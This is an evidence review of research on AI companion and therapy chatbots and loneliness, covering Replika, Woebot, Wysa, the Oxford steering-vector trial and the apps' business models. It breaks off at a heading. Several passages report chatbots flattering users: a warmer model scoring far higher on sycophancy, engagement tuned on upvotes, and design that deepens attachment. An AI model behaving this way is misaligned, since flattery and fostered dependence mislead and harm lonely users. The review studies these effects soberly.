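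The comparison with a human is less impressive than it sounds because the human was a stranger doing the same paid task online. Loneliness fell by about seven points among people who talked to the bot and about three among those who watched YouTube videos, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that difference could be due to chance. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding one confusing question, though the results were similar with those people included.

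In a second experiment, people talked to an improved bot, which could remember earlier conversations, for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. A comparison group rated their loneliness once a day but didn't talk to the bot.

The gap in loneliness between people who had just chatted and people who had only filled in the questionnaire stayed about the same all week, which suggests that these bits of relief didn't add up. Loneliness gradually fell in both groups. De Freitas and colleagues suggest this may be because a daily question about participants' feelings seemed caring. The working paper's summary said that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), says instead that it provides "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which describes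 the result better.

The relief seems to come mainly from feeling heard. When the researchers compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very basic chatbot, feeling heard explained more of the difference than the bot's conversational skill did. In a further experiment, distraction and the chance to talk about oneself did not fully account for the benefit. This supports Kuyda's view that people want someone who listens, at least during a conversation of about 15 minutes.

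### A chatbot or a classmate

A trial at the University of British Columbia tested whether such relief lasts and compared the chatbot with a tougher alternative. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student. Others texted Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

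Over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% both among students who talked to a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote 14 sentences in a journal. Sam slightly improved students' moods compared with journaling, but it did not reduce their loneliness any further.

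Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. But the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks people need to give support as well as receive it. Replika's makers had a similar idea when they scripted a character with struggles of its own. The researchers built Sam mainly to provide support, so they didn't test whether a chatbot that also needed support would have done better.

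Unlike a chatbot, a classmate can also have lunch with a student and introduce them to friends. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students who texted a peer swapped contact details at the end, while very few of Sam's users kept talking to it. She also notes that the student pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have given them an advantage. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with.

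The trial is more relevant to the 24-year-old newcomer than to the elderly widower. A university has thousands of people of the same age who also need friends, and someone only has to introduce them. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, accepts that a companion app could be more valuable to isolated people such as elderly adults.

### A month of talking about oneself

The largest trial had the worst result. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and ate more dinners alone. According to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the trial had 12,365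 participants, and those who talked to AI also spent less time with friends and family in person.

Before the trial, the researchers described in their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), how talking to an AI might help or harm people. It might help them sort out their feelings or encourage them to brood. It might support their relationships or take time away from other people. The plan also lists the risk that an AI will take the user's side in a quarrel and deepen the grievance.

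Still, participants chose their own tool, and the examples they were given were general assistants such as ChatGPT, so this was not a trial of companion apps. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the assignment. Being told to discuss your worries every day for a month might make you brood whether you use a chatbot or a diary, and the comparison group did neither. The effects may also be very small, because the researchers planned a trial big enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice.

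Participants rated the conversations as pleasant on average, even though the experience as a whole left them worse off. A company that judges its chatbot by whether users enjoyed the chat, as Luka did when it trained Replika on upvotes, could therefore miss this kind of harm.

### What users report about Replika

People who choose Replika for themselves often describe much larger benefits than any trial has found. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* surveyed 1,006 students who used it. They were lonelier than typical students but felt well supported. Some valued Replika as a friend who was always there and didn't judge them, and often said it made them less anxious. Others used it much as they would a therapist. One student said that answering Replika's questions and reading its diary entries about them "allows me to see who I am from another perspective".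 A third group described changes in how they thought and behaved. About 3% of the students said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

A survey like this can show what some people value about Replika, but not how often the app helps, because students who tried it, felt nothing and deleted it weren't surveyed. Without a control group, it also can't show that Replika caused the improvements. And because the students were surveyed only once, the results can't show whether lonely students sought out Replika or Replika kept them lonely.

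The reports about suicide still deserve to be taken seriously. About 30 people said the app kept them from suicide. They can be wrong about why they survived, but a trial of a few hundred volunteers would probably miss an effect this rare. If even a few of them are right, the app has saved lives. The survey has no comparable count of people the app harmed.

*User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, the 2020 study that Replika's chief executive quotes, contains some of the best evidence of individual users becoming more capable. One woman, aged 48, said Replika had reduced her anxiety enough that she could now drive through traffic in town. A CBT therapist would recognise this as exposure, and she seems to have done it without being taught how. Another woman, aged 57, said people who knew nothing about her Replika could see the change in her. But other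 users in the study said Replika had made no difference to them, or that they weren't sure whether it had.

App store reviews lean the same way. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of 14,440 Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.73 stars, and the rest averaged 3.96. Lonely users evidently like the app, but as the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't prove that it made them less lonely.

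### Two years of Reddit posts

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts to study people who had chosen Replika, rather than relying on those people's own accounts of its effects. They identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected everything each had posted on the site in the year before and the year after they first joined a discussion on a Replika forum. They then compared changes in these users' language with changes among similar Reddit users who discussed Alexa or Google Assistant, or who hadn't posted about AI assistants. After matching, the analysis covered 1,984 Replika users and more than 12,000 others.

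The results were mixed. Replika users' posts became more emotional, focused more on other people, and expressed more grief, but they also contained more language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

This method avoids some of the weaknesses of a survey. The researchers compared changes over time, so the result would not appear just because Replika users had always been gloomier than other people. The method fails if something else changed in the users' lives at about the same time, which is a serious problem here because people often turn to a companion when a marriage ends or their friends drift away. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post by someone on a fixed income who was losing friends and wanted to know whether Replika could help, so that person's loneliness clearly began before they used the app.

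The software may also have misclassified posts because of their subject. It was trained to recognise loneliness using a Reddit forum for lonely people, so it might well count a cheerful post about how Replika got someone through a lonely winter as a lonely one. The date someone first posts about an app also isn't the date they started using it.

The researchers also interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, most of whom had tried several. They described feeling accepted, and some had practised conversations with the chatbot and become more confident with people. They also described relying on it too much and withdrawing from others, and these risks changed as the relationship deepened. People who practise with a chatbot can evidently end up using it in place of human company, though interviews with 15 volunteers can't show how often this happens.

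Another reason to be careful with the Reddit results is that the researchers found their Replika users through posts written from January 2023 onwards, and in February many people on those forums were grieving over something the company had done.

### February 2023

Until February, Luka sold erotic role-play as part of a paid Replika subscription. De Freitas and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their character. Early that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, users everywhere found that companions that had been affectionate for months or years would no longer take part in erotic role-play and changed the subject instead.

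Many users wrote on Reddit that their companion had turned cold, or that the one they loved had died and a stranger had taken its place. Moderators of the main Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before 1 February.

Some of the anger came from people who had paid for a feature and lost it. But many users also grieved, which customers don't usually do when a feature is cancelled. They still had a character with the same name and face that would talk to them all day, but it no longer behaved like the one they knew. Their grief shows that they had become attached to it, in some cases very strongly.

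We can learn much less about dependence from the episode. People can grieve for a friend without having needed that friend too much, so the users' distress in February doesn't show whether Replika had been doing them good or taking the place of other people in their lives. We also don't know how many Replika users felt this way, because those who weren't upset had little reason to post.

The reaction is compatible with the Princeton trial, in which few people kept using Replika once nobody was paying them. Most people who are given a companion app apparently never grow attached to it. Some who seek one out do, and after a year or two they may be attached enough for a software update to hurt them badly. A five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, found a milder effect in people whom researchers encouraged to discuss their feelings with general chatbots.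 They grew more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how soon researchers questioned people. De Freitas and colleagues did so right after the conversation, when most people would feel better after a kind word. The Canadian students also felt better after talking to Sam, but a questionnaire two weeks later showed that they were still as lonely as the journal writers.

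*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, surveying them four times about their loneliness and their use of chatbots for company. People whose use increased tended to be lonelier at a later survey, and people who became lonelier tended to use chatbots more. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that both effects were small. He suggested that chatbots might be "social junk food", but he wouldn't call the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be causing both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

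Time can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and Guo's students were still doing better after five months. They were also much lonelier at the start than the people in most of the other studies, so they had more room to improve. An evening with a chatbot might replace an evening with friends, but only for someone who has friends to see.

Other evidence about isolated users is divided. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. People with few friends may turn to a companion most on their worst days, so this link doesn't show that the companion harmed them. A pilot without a comparison group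 couldn't show that the chatbot helped them, either. The widower's case, which is the strongest argument for companion apps, remains largely untested.

Results also depend on the questionnaire. In the year-long study, greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but no significant decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) examined 467 people who used AI socially, about a fifth of them through dedicated companion apps. Those with closer bonds to their AI felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly linked to their general loneliness. A user can truthfully report both feeling loved by their companion and having nobody to turn to.

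A company that asks only the first question will get a flattering answer. The French researchers asked people how many dinners they had eaten alone in the past week. That measure is cruder, but affection is less likely to distort it. Nobody has yet used it in a long trial with people who had already decided to try Replika. Researchers could recruit people on the day they meant to download the app, ask half to wait six months, and count the dinners eaten alone in both groups.

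## Does relationship-seeking design itself cause attachment?

When Luka changed Replika's companions in February 2023, some users grieved as if a partner had died. Nothing similar seems to have followed Woebot's closure in 2025. Replika's design includes a good deal of relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour by which a chatbot invites a personal bond, such as claiming feelings or describing a life of its own. This may have made its users more attached, but different kinds of people download the two apps, and that alone could explain the difference in attachment.

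Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot. One large trial that did so found that relationship-seeking makes people modestly more attached. It did not include a skill-teaching bot, and the few trials that have included one hardly measured attachment.

### Different people choose each app

Shirvani and colleagues point out that Woebot and Wysa are presented as self-help tools. Someone who panics before exams will therefore probably choose one of them, while someone whose marriage has just ended may well choose a companion app.

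Suppose 40% of lonely people and 10% of everyone else become attached to whatever app they use. If 70% of a companion app's users are lonely, 31% of its users will become attached. If only 20% of a skill-teaching bot's users are lonely, 16% of its users will. The companion app would seem to cause almost twice as much attachment, although the design makes no difference in this example.

Many people presumably choose Replika because they already want an artificial friend. That desire is much harder to adjust for than loneliness, which researchers can adjust for if they have measured it.

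*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, notes that there are more randomised trials of therapeutic chatbots, whereas research on companions relies more on interviews and observation. For example, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study in which Laestadius and colleagues read Replika users' forum posts and picked out features that might encourage dependence, including a humanlike appearance and a character that expresses intense needs. Both features could plausibly have this effect, but the posts can't show how the same users would have felt about a plainer chatbot.

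### One model at five settings

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave all participants the same language model but varied how strongly it sought a relationship. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the model was by using a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. If h is the model's own numbers at that layer and v is the vector, the steered model continues with h + λv. The researchers choose λ. A positive value makes the model more relationship-seeking,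 a negative value makes it less so, and values further from zero have a stronger effect.

To find v, the team used language models to write thousands of conversations, each with two possible replies. One reply invited a personal bond, for instance by joking, expressing emotion, claiming lived experience or showing personal interest in the user. The other avoided all this. They then trained v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

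The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and modify, and the five settings of λ were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. Told that Maya hasn't answered a message, it might say at +1 that it knows how much being ignored hurts and has been thinking about the user all day. At −1 it might list some common reasons for late replies. (These replies are invented.)

The researchers steered the model instead of simply instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can get a model to drop its instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a closer friend or a plainer tool, the instructed models changed their manner much more than the steered model, which hardly changed. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed more relationship-seeking at higher settings and that its replies still made sense.

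For the main trial, the team recruited 2,028 UK adults who were representative of the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to conversations about either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. About 90% of those who started completed the final session, and the rate was similar across groups. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

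### More attachment, but no better health

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" on a scale from 0 to 100. People with the two relationship-seeking settings averaged 6.0 points higher than people with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Participants were assigned to the settings at random, so the chatbot's behaviour caused the difference. Sadness at parting is a central sign of attachment, so relationship-seeking design does cause attachment, at least for this model and these people.

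The effect is modest. The average rating across all groups was in the 40s, so even people who talked to a cold, formal chatbot were often a little sad when the week ended. Attachment was strongest at the 0.5 setting and lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a chatbot makes people uneasy when it overdoes the emotion or claims too much of a life. They also tested 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at a setting of 0.28, which is fairly close to the 0.5 that produced the most attachment.

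Ticking a box about feeling sad takes no effort, so the researchers also tested whether participants would spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately for the same pay. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and these people had also reported much more sadness than the rest. But the two relationship-seeking settings together did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the two avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Nearly 16% of those people felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other settings. The test therefore only partly supports the ratings.

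Relationship-seeking did not improve emotional or social health over the four weeks. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and 0.04 on social health (loneliness and social contact). The trial was large enough to make a benefit of much more than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial also had a null result, but it could have missed an effect several times larger. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this advantage shrank over the month.

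Memory had surprisingly little effect, considering how much companion apps emphasise it. Participants noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but even those without the memory feature found the warm versions more personalised than the cold ones, so warmth may partly create the impression of being known. Four weeks may also be too short a test, because being remembered after a year is more impressive than being remembered after a few days.

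### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but someone may check their phone more often while enjoying it less.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the other half from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones.

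Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After a month, people who had used those versions also scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect. People also felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks, and this decline was steepest with the warm versions.

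The researchers acknowledge that novelty also wears off in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They think the difference is that a good relationship brings benefits, and they found none here. This is a fair argument, though four weeks is early to expect much from any relationship.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sorry that something is over without craving more of it. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. The warm versions were still the more engaging ones on the last day, so people had not come to dislike them.

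Whatever one thinks about wanting, the finding about liking means that a developer who compares two versions by asking people to rate a single conversation will overestimate how much those people would prefer the warmer version a month later. Luka used to train Replika on thumbs-up votes for individual replies, which had the same weakness.

### Forty-three people in a thousand

Over the month, about 45% of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more, 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The other 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency may be forming.

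The reported number needed to harm, a figure doctors use for the side effects of drugs, was 23. This means that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person would show the pattern, or about 43 extra people per 1,000. By a rough calculation from the published odds ratio, about 210 people in 1,000 would show it with a relationship-avoiding chatbot and about 250 with a relationship-seeking one.

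There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. That is about 91 extra cases per 1,000 people, a rise from roughly 180 to 270. This is probably the more relevant comparison for companion apps, which combine a warm manner with personal conversation.

"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. They classified people only by whether each trend went up or down, so someone who became slightly sadder and slightly more bored would count. Nearly a fifth of the people who debated policy with a cold chatbot showed this pattern, so it must include a good deal of ordinary boredom and regret that the study was ending. The increase is still worth worrying about in a product with millions of users, but people who seek out a companion may react more or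 less strongly than paid volunteers, and we can't tell which from the trial.

### What the cold version left out

None of the five versions taught skills. If the user who thinks Maya is sick of them wrote to a relationship-avoiding model, it might give sensible information in a formal tone, but it would not lead them through a thought exercise or check the next day whether they had written to her. Woebot did teach skills, and it was also friendly and told jokes. Kirk and colleagues say their results apply to general-purpose AI used for emotional support, not to AI trained for therapy. So the trial shows what happens when a chatbot becomes warmer, but not whether people would be better off with Wysa than with Replika.

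As the model became warmer, it also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to being agreed with. A skill-teaching bot could in principle be warm without flattering users, by being kind to them while asking for evidence against the thought.

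The subject of the conversations also mattered. The table shows each feature's average effect on ratings from 0 to 100 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking instead of avoiding | Emotional topics instead of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
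| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Being comfortable telling it personal things | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Emotional topics raised reliance about three times as much as a relationship-seeking manner did, and the gap in reliance between emotional and non-emotional topics widened from week to week. Skill-teaching bots and companion apps both invite people to talk about their troubles, so some users may come to rely on a skill-teaching bot even if its manner is plain.

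Whether that is bad depends on what "relying" means. The researchers combined two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. The first could be an early sign of dependence. For a skill-teaching bot, the second is close to skill enactment, which the bot is meant to produce. A user who tried a thought exercise because the bot had suggested it would score higher on reliance. Some difference between the topics was also to be expected, because people get few chances in an ordinary week to act on a policy debate.

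The people who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than the people who had only one session, so the researchers think emotional conversation was a missed opportunity more than a source of harm. That comparison is less reliable, because people weren't randomly assigned to one session or a month of sessions. Still, it gives little support to the idea that talking to a chatbot about feelings is enough to improve them.

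### Nine versions of a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other large experiment, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The experiment randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions for four weeks, combining three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

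The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Oxford trial. An engaging voice is a different and possibly milder change than a steering vector. Each condition also had only about 110 people, compared with about 400 at each of the Oxford trial's settings, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

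In every condition, people who used the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. But participants chose how much to use it, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes. For example, someone whose partner moves out in the second week may talk to the chatbot for an hour every night and be much lonelier by the end of the month, even if the conversations helped a little.

The link may still be partly causal, since time spent with a chatbot is time that could be spent with other people. Researchers could test this by limiting daily use for some people and not others. Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it socially, tended to be more dependent on it. This is another reason to expect different results from people who choose Woebot and people who choose Replika, even if the apps were identical.

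### Structured bots against open-ended ones

Three smaller trials come closer to comparing the two designs. Each tested a structured bot and one that held open conversations, either against each other or together. None of the open-ended bots was a companion app like Replika.

The most recent study, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026), compared an app called ChatMind with ChatGPT and with no treatment. ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, in which people say what they want to change and get help finding a small step towards it. The ChatGPT group talked about whatever was bothering them. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks.

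Among the 147 participants, depression scores on a 27-point scale fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. The margin of error on the 0.2-point difference between the bots was more than two points in either direction, so one bot could have been nearly twice as good as the other. Only 17 of the 44 people assigned to ChatMind completed all their sessions, compared with 38 of the 60 assigned to ChatGPT. ChatMind required a promotional code, which may have discouraged some people. The paper is also inconsistent about dropout. Its text implies that 16 people in the ChatMind group missed the final survey, while a table lists 29 dropouts.

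ChatGPT also mixes advice into open-ended conversation. Someone who tells it about a bad week will often get a list of things to try, some of them from CBT. This overlap may be why the structured app had no clear advantage.

*A chatbot for mental health support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of Emohaa, a Chinese system with two parts. One led users through CBT exercises and guided writing. The other was a language model that offered emotional support in conversation. For three weeks, 72 people used the exercises alone, 70 used both parts, and 105 were on a waiting list.

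On a scale from 9 to 36, depression fell by about 1.2 points with the exercises alone and 1.5 with the exercises and the listener, while it rose by about one point in the waiting group. Adding the listener made no significant difference to any symptom immediately afterwards. The researchers reported a later benefit for sleep, but only 16 people from one group and 27 from the other answered that survey.

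The researchers didn't test the listener alone, which would have been the most useful comparison here. They thought it would be unfair because language models at the time often gave incoherent replies. Some participants did complain that the listener's answers were rigid or irrelevant, but 18 of the 31 who rated it said it made them feel heard. Current models are far better at conversation, so there is now little reason to avoid the comparison.

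The structured bot did best in the oldest of the three trials. In *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) assigned 148 Chinese students to XiaoE, an e-book about depression, or Xiaoai, a chatbot built for small talk. XiaoE taught a CBT-based module each day for a week. Depression scores fell by 2.4 points with XiaoE and 1.4 with the book, and barely changed with Xiaoai. The effect size was 0.51 after the week and 0.31 a month later, when the advantage over the book was no longer clear.

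Xiaoai was a weak comparison, since the researchers asked students to discuss set topics such as self-esteem with a bot that wasn't designed for those topics. Students' ratings of their bond averaged 18.5 out of 20 for XiaoE, 17.3 for Xiaoai and 17.1 for the e-book. The bot that taught skills got the highest score, but if students report a strong bond even with an e-book, a high score for a chatbot doesn't show that they would miss it.

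The three trials suggest that structured exercises relieve symptoms at least as well as open conversation with a general chatbot. But an app that leaves its users unable to stop using it could relieve symptoms as well as one that leaves them able to cope alone. None of the trials examined whether people could use a skill without the bot, or how they felt about losing it.

### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to a skill-teaching bot or a companion app and measured both skills and attachment after taking the app away. The simplest such trial would compare existing products, such as Wysa and Replika. Its results could help people choose the app likely to suit them better, but wouldn't show why it does, because the apps differ in dozens of ways.

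To find out why, researchers could build four bots from the same language model. Two would teach exercises and two would hold open conversations. In each pair, one would be designed to build a relationship with the user and the other would be polite but impersonal. Four groups of volunteers would each use one of the bots, and a fifth group would get a notebook. Volunteers would have to be willing to use any of the five options, and researchers would record which one each person would have chosen. The results would show whether people who want a companion become more attached to every kind of bot or only to the relationship-seeking ones.

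Everyone would know from the start that access would end after eight weeks. Sadness in the last week would be some evidence of attachment, but not enough. Harvard's D3 Institute, summarising De Freitas's work on AI companions, lists four signs of an attachment relationship: people want to stay close to the other party, are distressed when they lose them, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from them to go out and do things independently. Kuyda hopes acceptance will give Replika's users that kind of security. If she is right, people who had grown attached to a warm bot should be coping better at month six, even if they had been taught no skills.

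The researchers would therefore ask about distress in the days after access ended and again a month later. They would also ask whether people had found a replacement bot and how often they had seen friends, and test their skills at month six. Someone who was sad for a week and then called a friend was attached to the bot, whereas someone who had stopped seeing friends and was still looking for a replacement after three months was probably dependent on it.

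The trial would have to be fairly large. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that CBT chatbots reduce depression by about 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups, and the difference between two bots is likely to be smaller. To detect a difference of 0.2 reliably, researchers need about 390 people on each side of the comparison. Because each feature appears in two of the four bots, about 200 people per bot would be enough to test teaching and warmth separately. If 30% dropped out, researchers would need to recruit about 1,120 people, plus the notebook group, still well below the number in the Oxford trial. Testing whether warmth makes the teaching more effective would take about four times as many people.

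Taking a companion away from lonely people could hurt some of them, so the trial would need careful monitoring and help for anyone who struggled. The Oxford team gave participants a button for reporting harm and explained the study's purpose at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems, but they were mostly ordinary adults who had talked to a chatbot for ten minutes a day. A trial that recruited isolated people should expect some of them to find losing the companion much harder.

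## How each kind of app earns its money

Which apps people can get depends partly on who will pay for them, so even a clear result from that trial would not settle the question. Woebot was free to its users and has closed. Wysa sells mainly to employers, insurers and health services, while Replika sells subscriptions to its users. Wysa, which also teaches skills, is still in business, and Woebot's founder blamed regulation for the closure, not a lack of customers, so these cases don't show that only companionship can make money.

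### Woebot's investors and customers

Woebot Health relied largely on investors' money. HLTH lists rounds of $8 million in 2018, $90 million in 2021 and $9.5 million in 2022. Those rounds total roughly $70 for each of the 1.5 million people who used the free app. In *Your thoughts and information are private* (2022), the company promised never to sell or share personal data with advertisers, which ruled out a common way of making money from a free app.

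Woebot's maker then turned to health providers, who would pay for the app and pass it on to patients. Darcy told Schweizer Monat that the company did this partly to avoid the incentives of the attention economy, and that it was also working with American regulators. "We have to hope that this is a business model that works out," she said.

The company did find customers. In 2023 it joined a payroll firm and an online clinic in offering a health benefit to small and midsize businesses. Later that year it signed a three-year agreement with Akron Children's, an Ohio hospital system, whose doctors recommended Woebot to teenagers with signs of depression or anxiety. Virtua Health in New Jersey followed in 2024, offering the app to patients who were in therapy or waiting for it. The app shut down more than a year before the Akron agreement was due to end in late 2026.

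Woebot Health also wanted to sell a treatment. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, gave a breakthrough designation to WB001, the company's eight-week programme for postpartum depression. The designation gives a company more attention from the FDA and a faster review, but it doesn't authorise the company to sell the product. DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* notes that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's products for adults, adolescents or new mothers.

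Darcy attributed Woebot's closure in June 2025 to AI moving faster than the FDA can regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). Aguilar, who wrote the story, adds that the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements was already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI, and that the agency had given no guidance on testing products built on language models. Darcy kept the company going with nine people working on something new that would avoid FDA oversight. The company does not seem to have announced a successor to Woebot since.

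Her explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Woebot Health had supplied health systems for years without FDA authorisation, so the rules had not kept its app off the market. Authorisation would have let the company claim that the app treated depression, and perhaps charge much more for it. Most likely, the existing contracts didn't bring in enough to pay for getting authorisation, but outsiders can't check this because the company was private.

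Woebot's users had no say in this. A user willing to pay $5 a month to keep the app had no way to do so.

### Wysa's contracts

Wysa kept its free consumer app and built a business around it. It charges different buyers very different prices for the same product. An undated page for small employers offers Wysa's premium version at $50 per employee a year and gives its App Store value as $75. On a British government marketplace, Wysa lists an app for people aged 11 and over at £1.80 to £4 per licence a year.

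The low price per licence understates the cost per user, because many people with a licence will never open the app. If one in twenty does, £4 per licence is £80 per user, which is more than the App Store price. Wysa's claim to cover 11 million lives is similarly ambiguous, since people can be covered by an employer's contract without using the app.

Part of what Wysa sells to NHS Talking Therapies is a separate product, a chatbot that takes referrals. It collects a patient's details and questionnaire scores before a clinician assesses them, and offers mindfulness exercises along the way. NICE, which advises the NHS on what to use, decided in 2025 that services could use the chatbot while the company gathered more evidence. NICE's *Information about the technologies* lists its price as £10,180 for setup, then £1.39 to £3.90 per referral, with lower rates for higher volumes. A service can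 add access to the self-help app, but the basic product handles intake, so the NHS is not always paying Wysa to teach skills.

Wysa began expanding into human care in 2025. In March it merged with April Health, which provides mental health care through family doctors' practices, and it later bought Kins, a physical therapy company. In announcing the Kins deal, Wysa said it was taking on healthcare services itself because healthcare is notoriously slow to adopt new technology. It also listed Singapore's health ministry and the insurers Vitality and Travelers among the organisations that have used its AI.

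Under a January 2026 agreement, for example, April Health provides psychiatrists and care managers to Pinehurst Medical Clinic, a North Carolina practice with more than 70 primary care providers. Eligible patients also get the Wysa app, and a care manager oversees its use. The bot is now one part of a larger service, and the clinic could reasonably value the psychiatrists more than the bot.

Wysa might want other sources of income because, according to its last available accounts, it spent about $1.60 for every dollar it earned. TheKredible, an Indian company-data service, reports revenue of ₹40.12 crore (about $4.8 million) for the year to March 2024, against expenses of ₹65.16 crore. Those figures predate both deals, and Wysa's finances may be quite different now. By mid-2026 it had also won a £5.3 million grant from the health foundation Wellcome to adapt its programme for adolescent girls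 in rural India. The grant is larger than Wysa's 2023–24 revenue, but it pays for a specific study and won't recur every year.

So a skill-teaching bot can stay in business, but on this evidence it has needed investors, grants and a growing amount of human care to sell alongside it.

### Replika's subscribers

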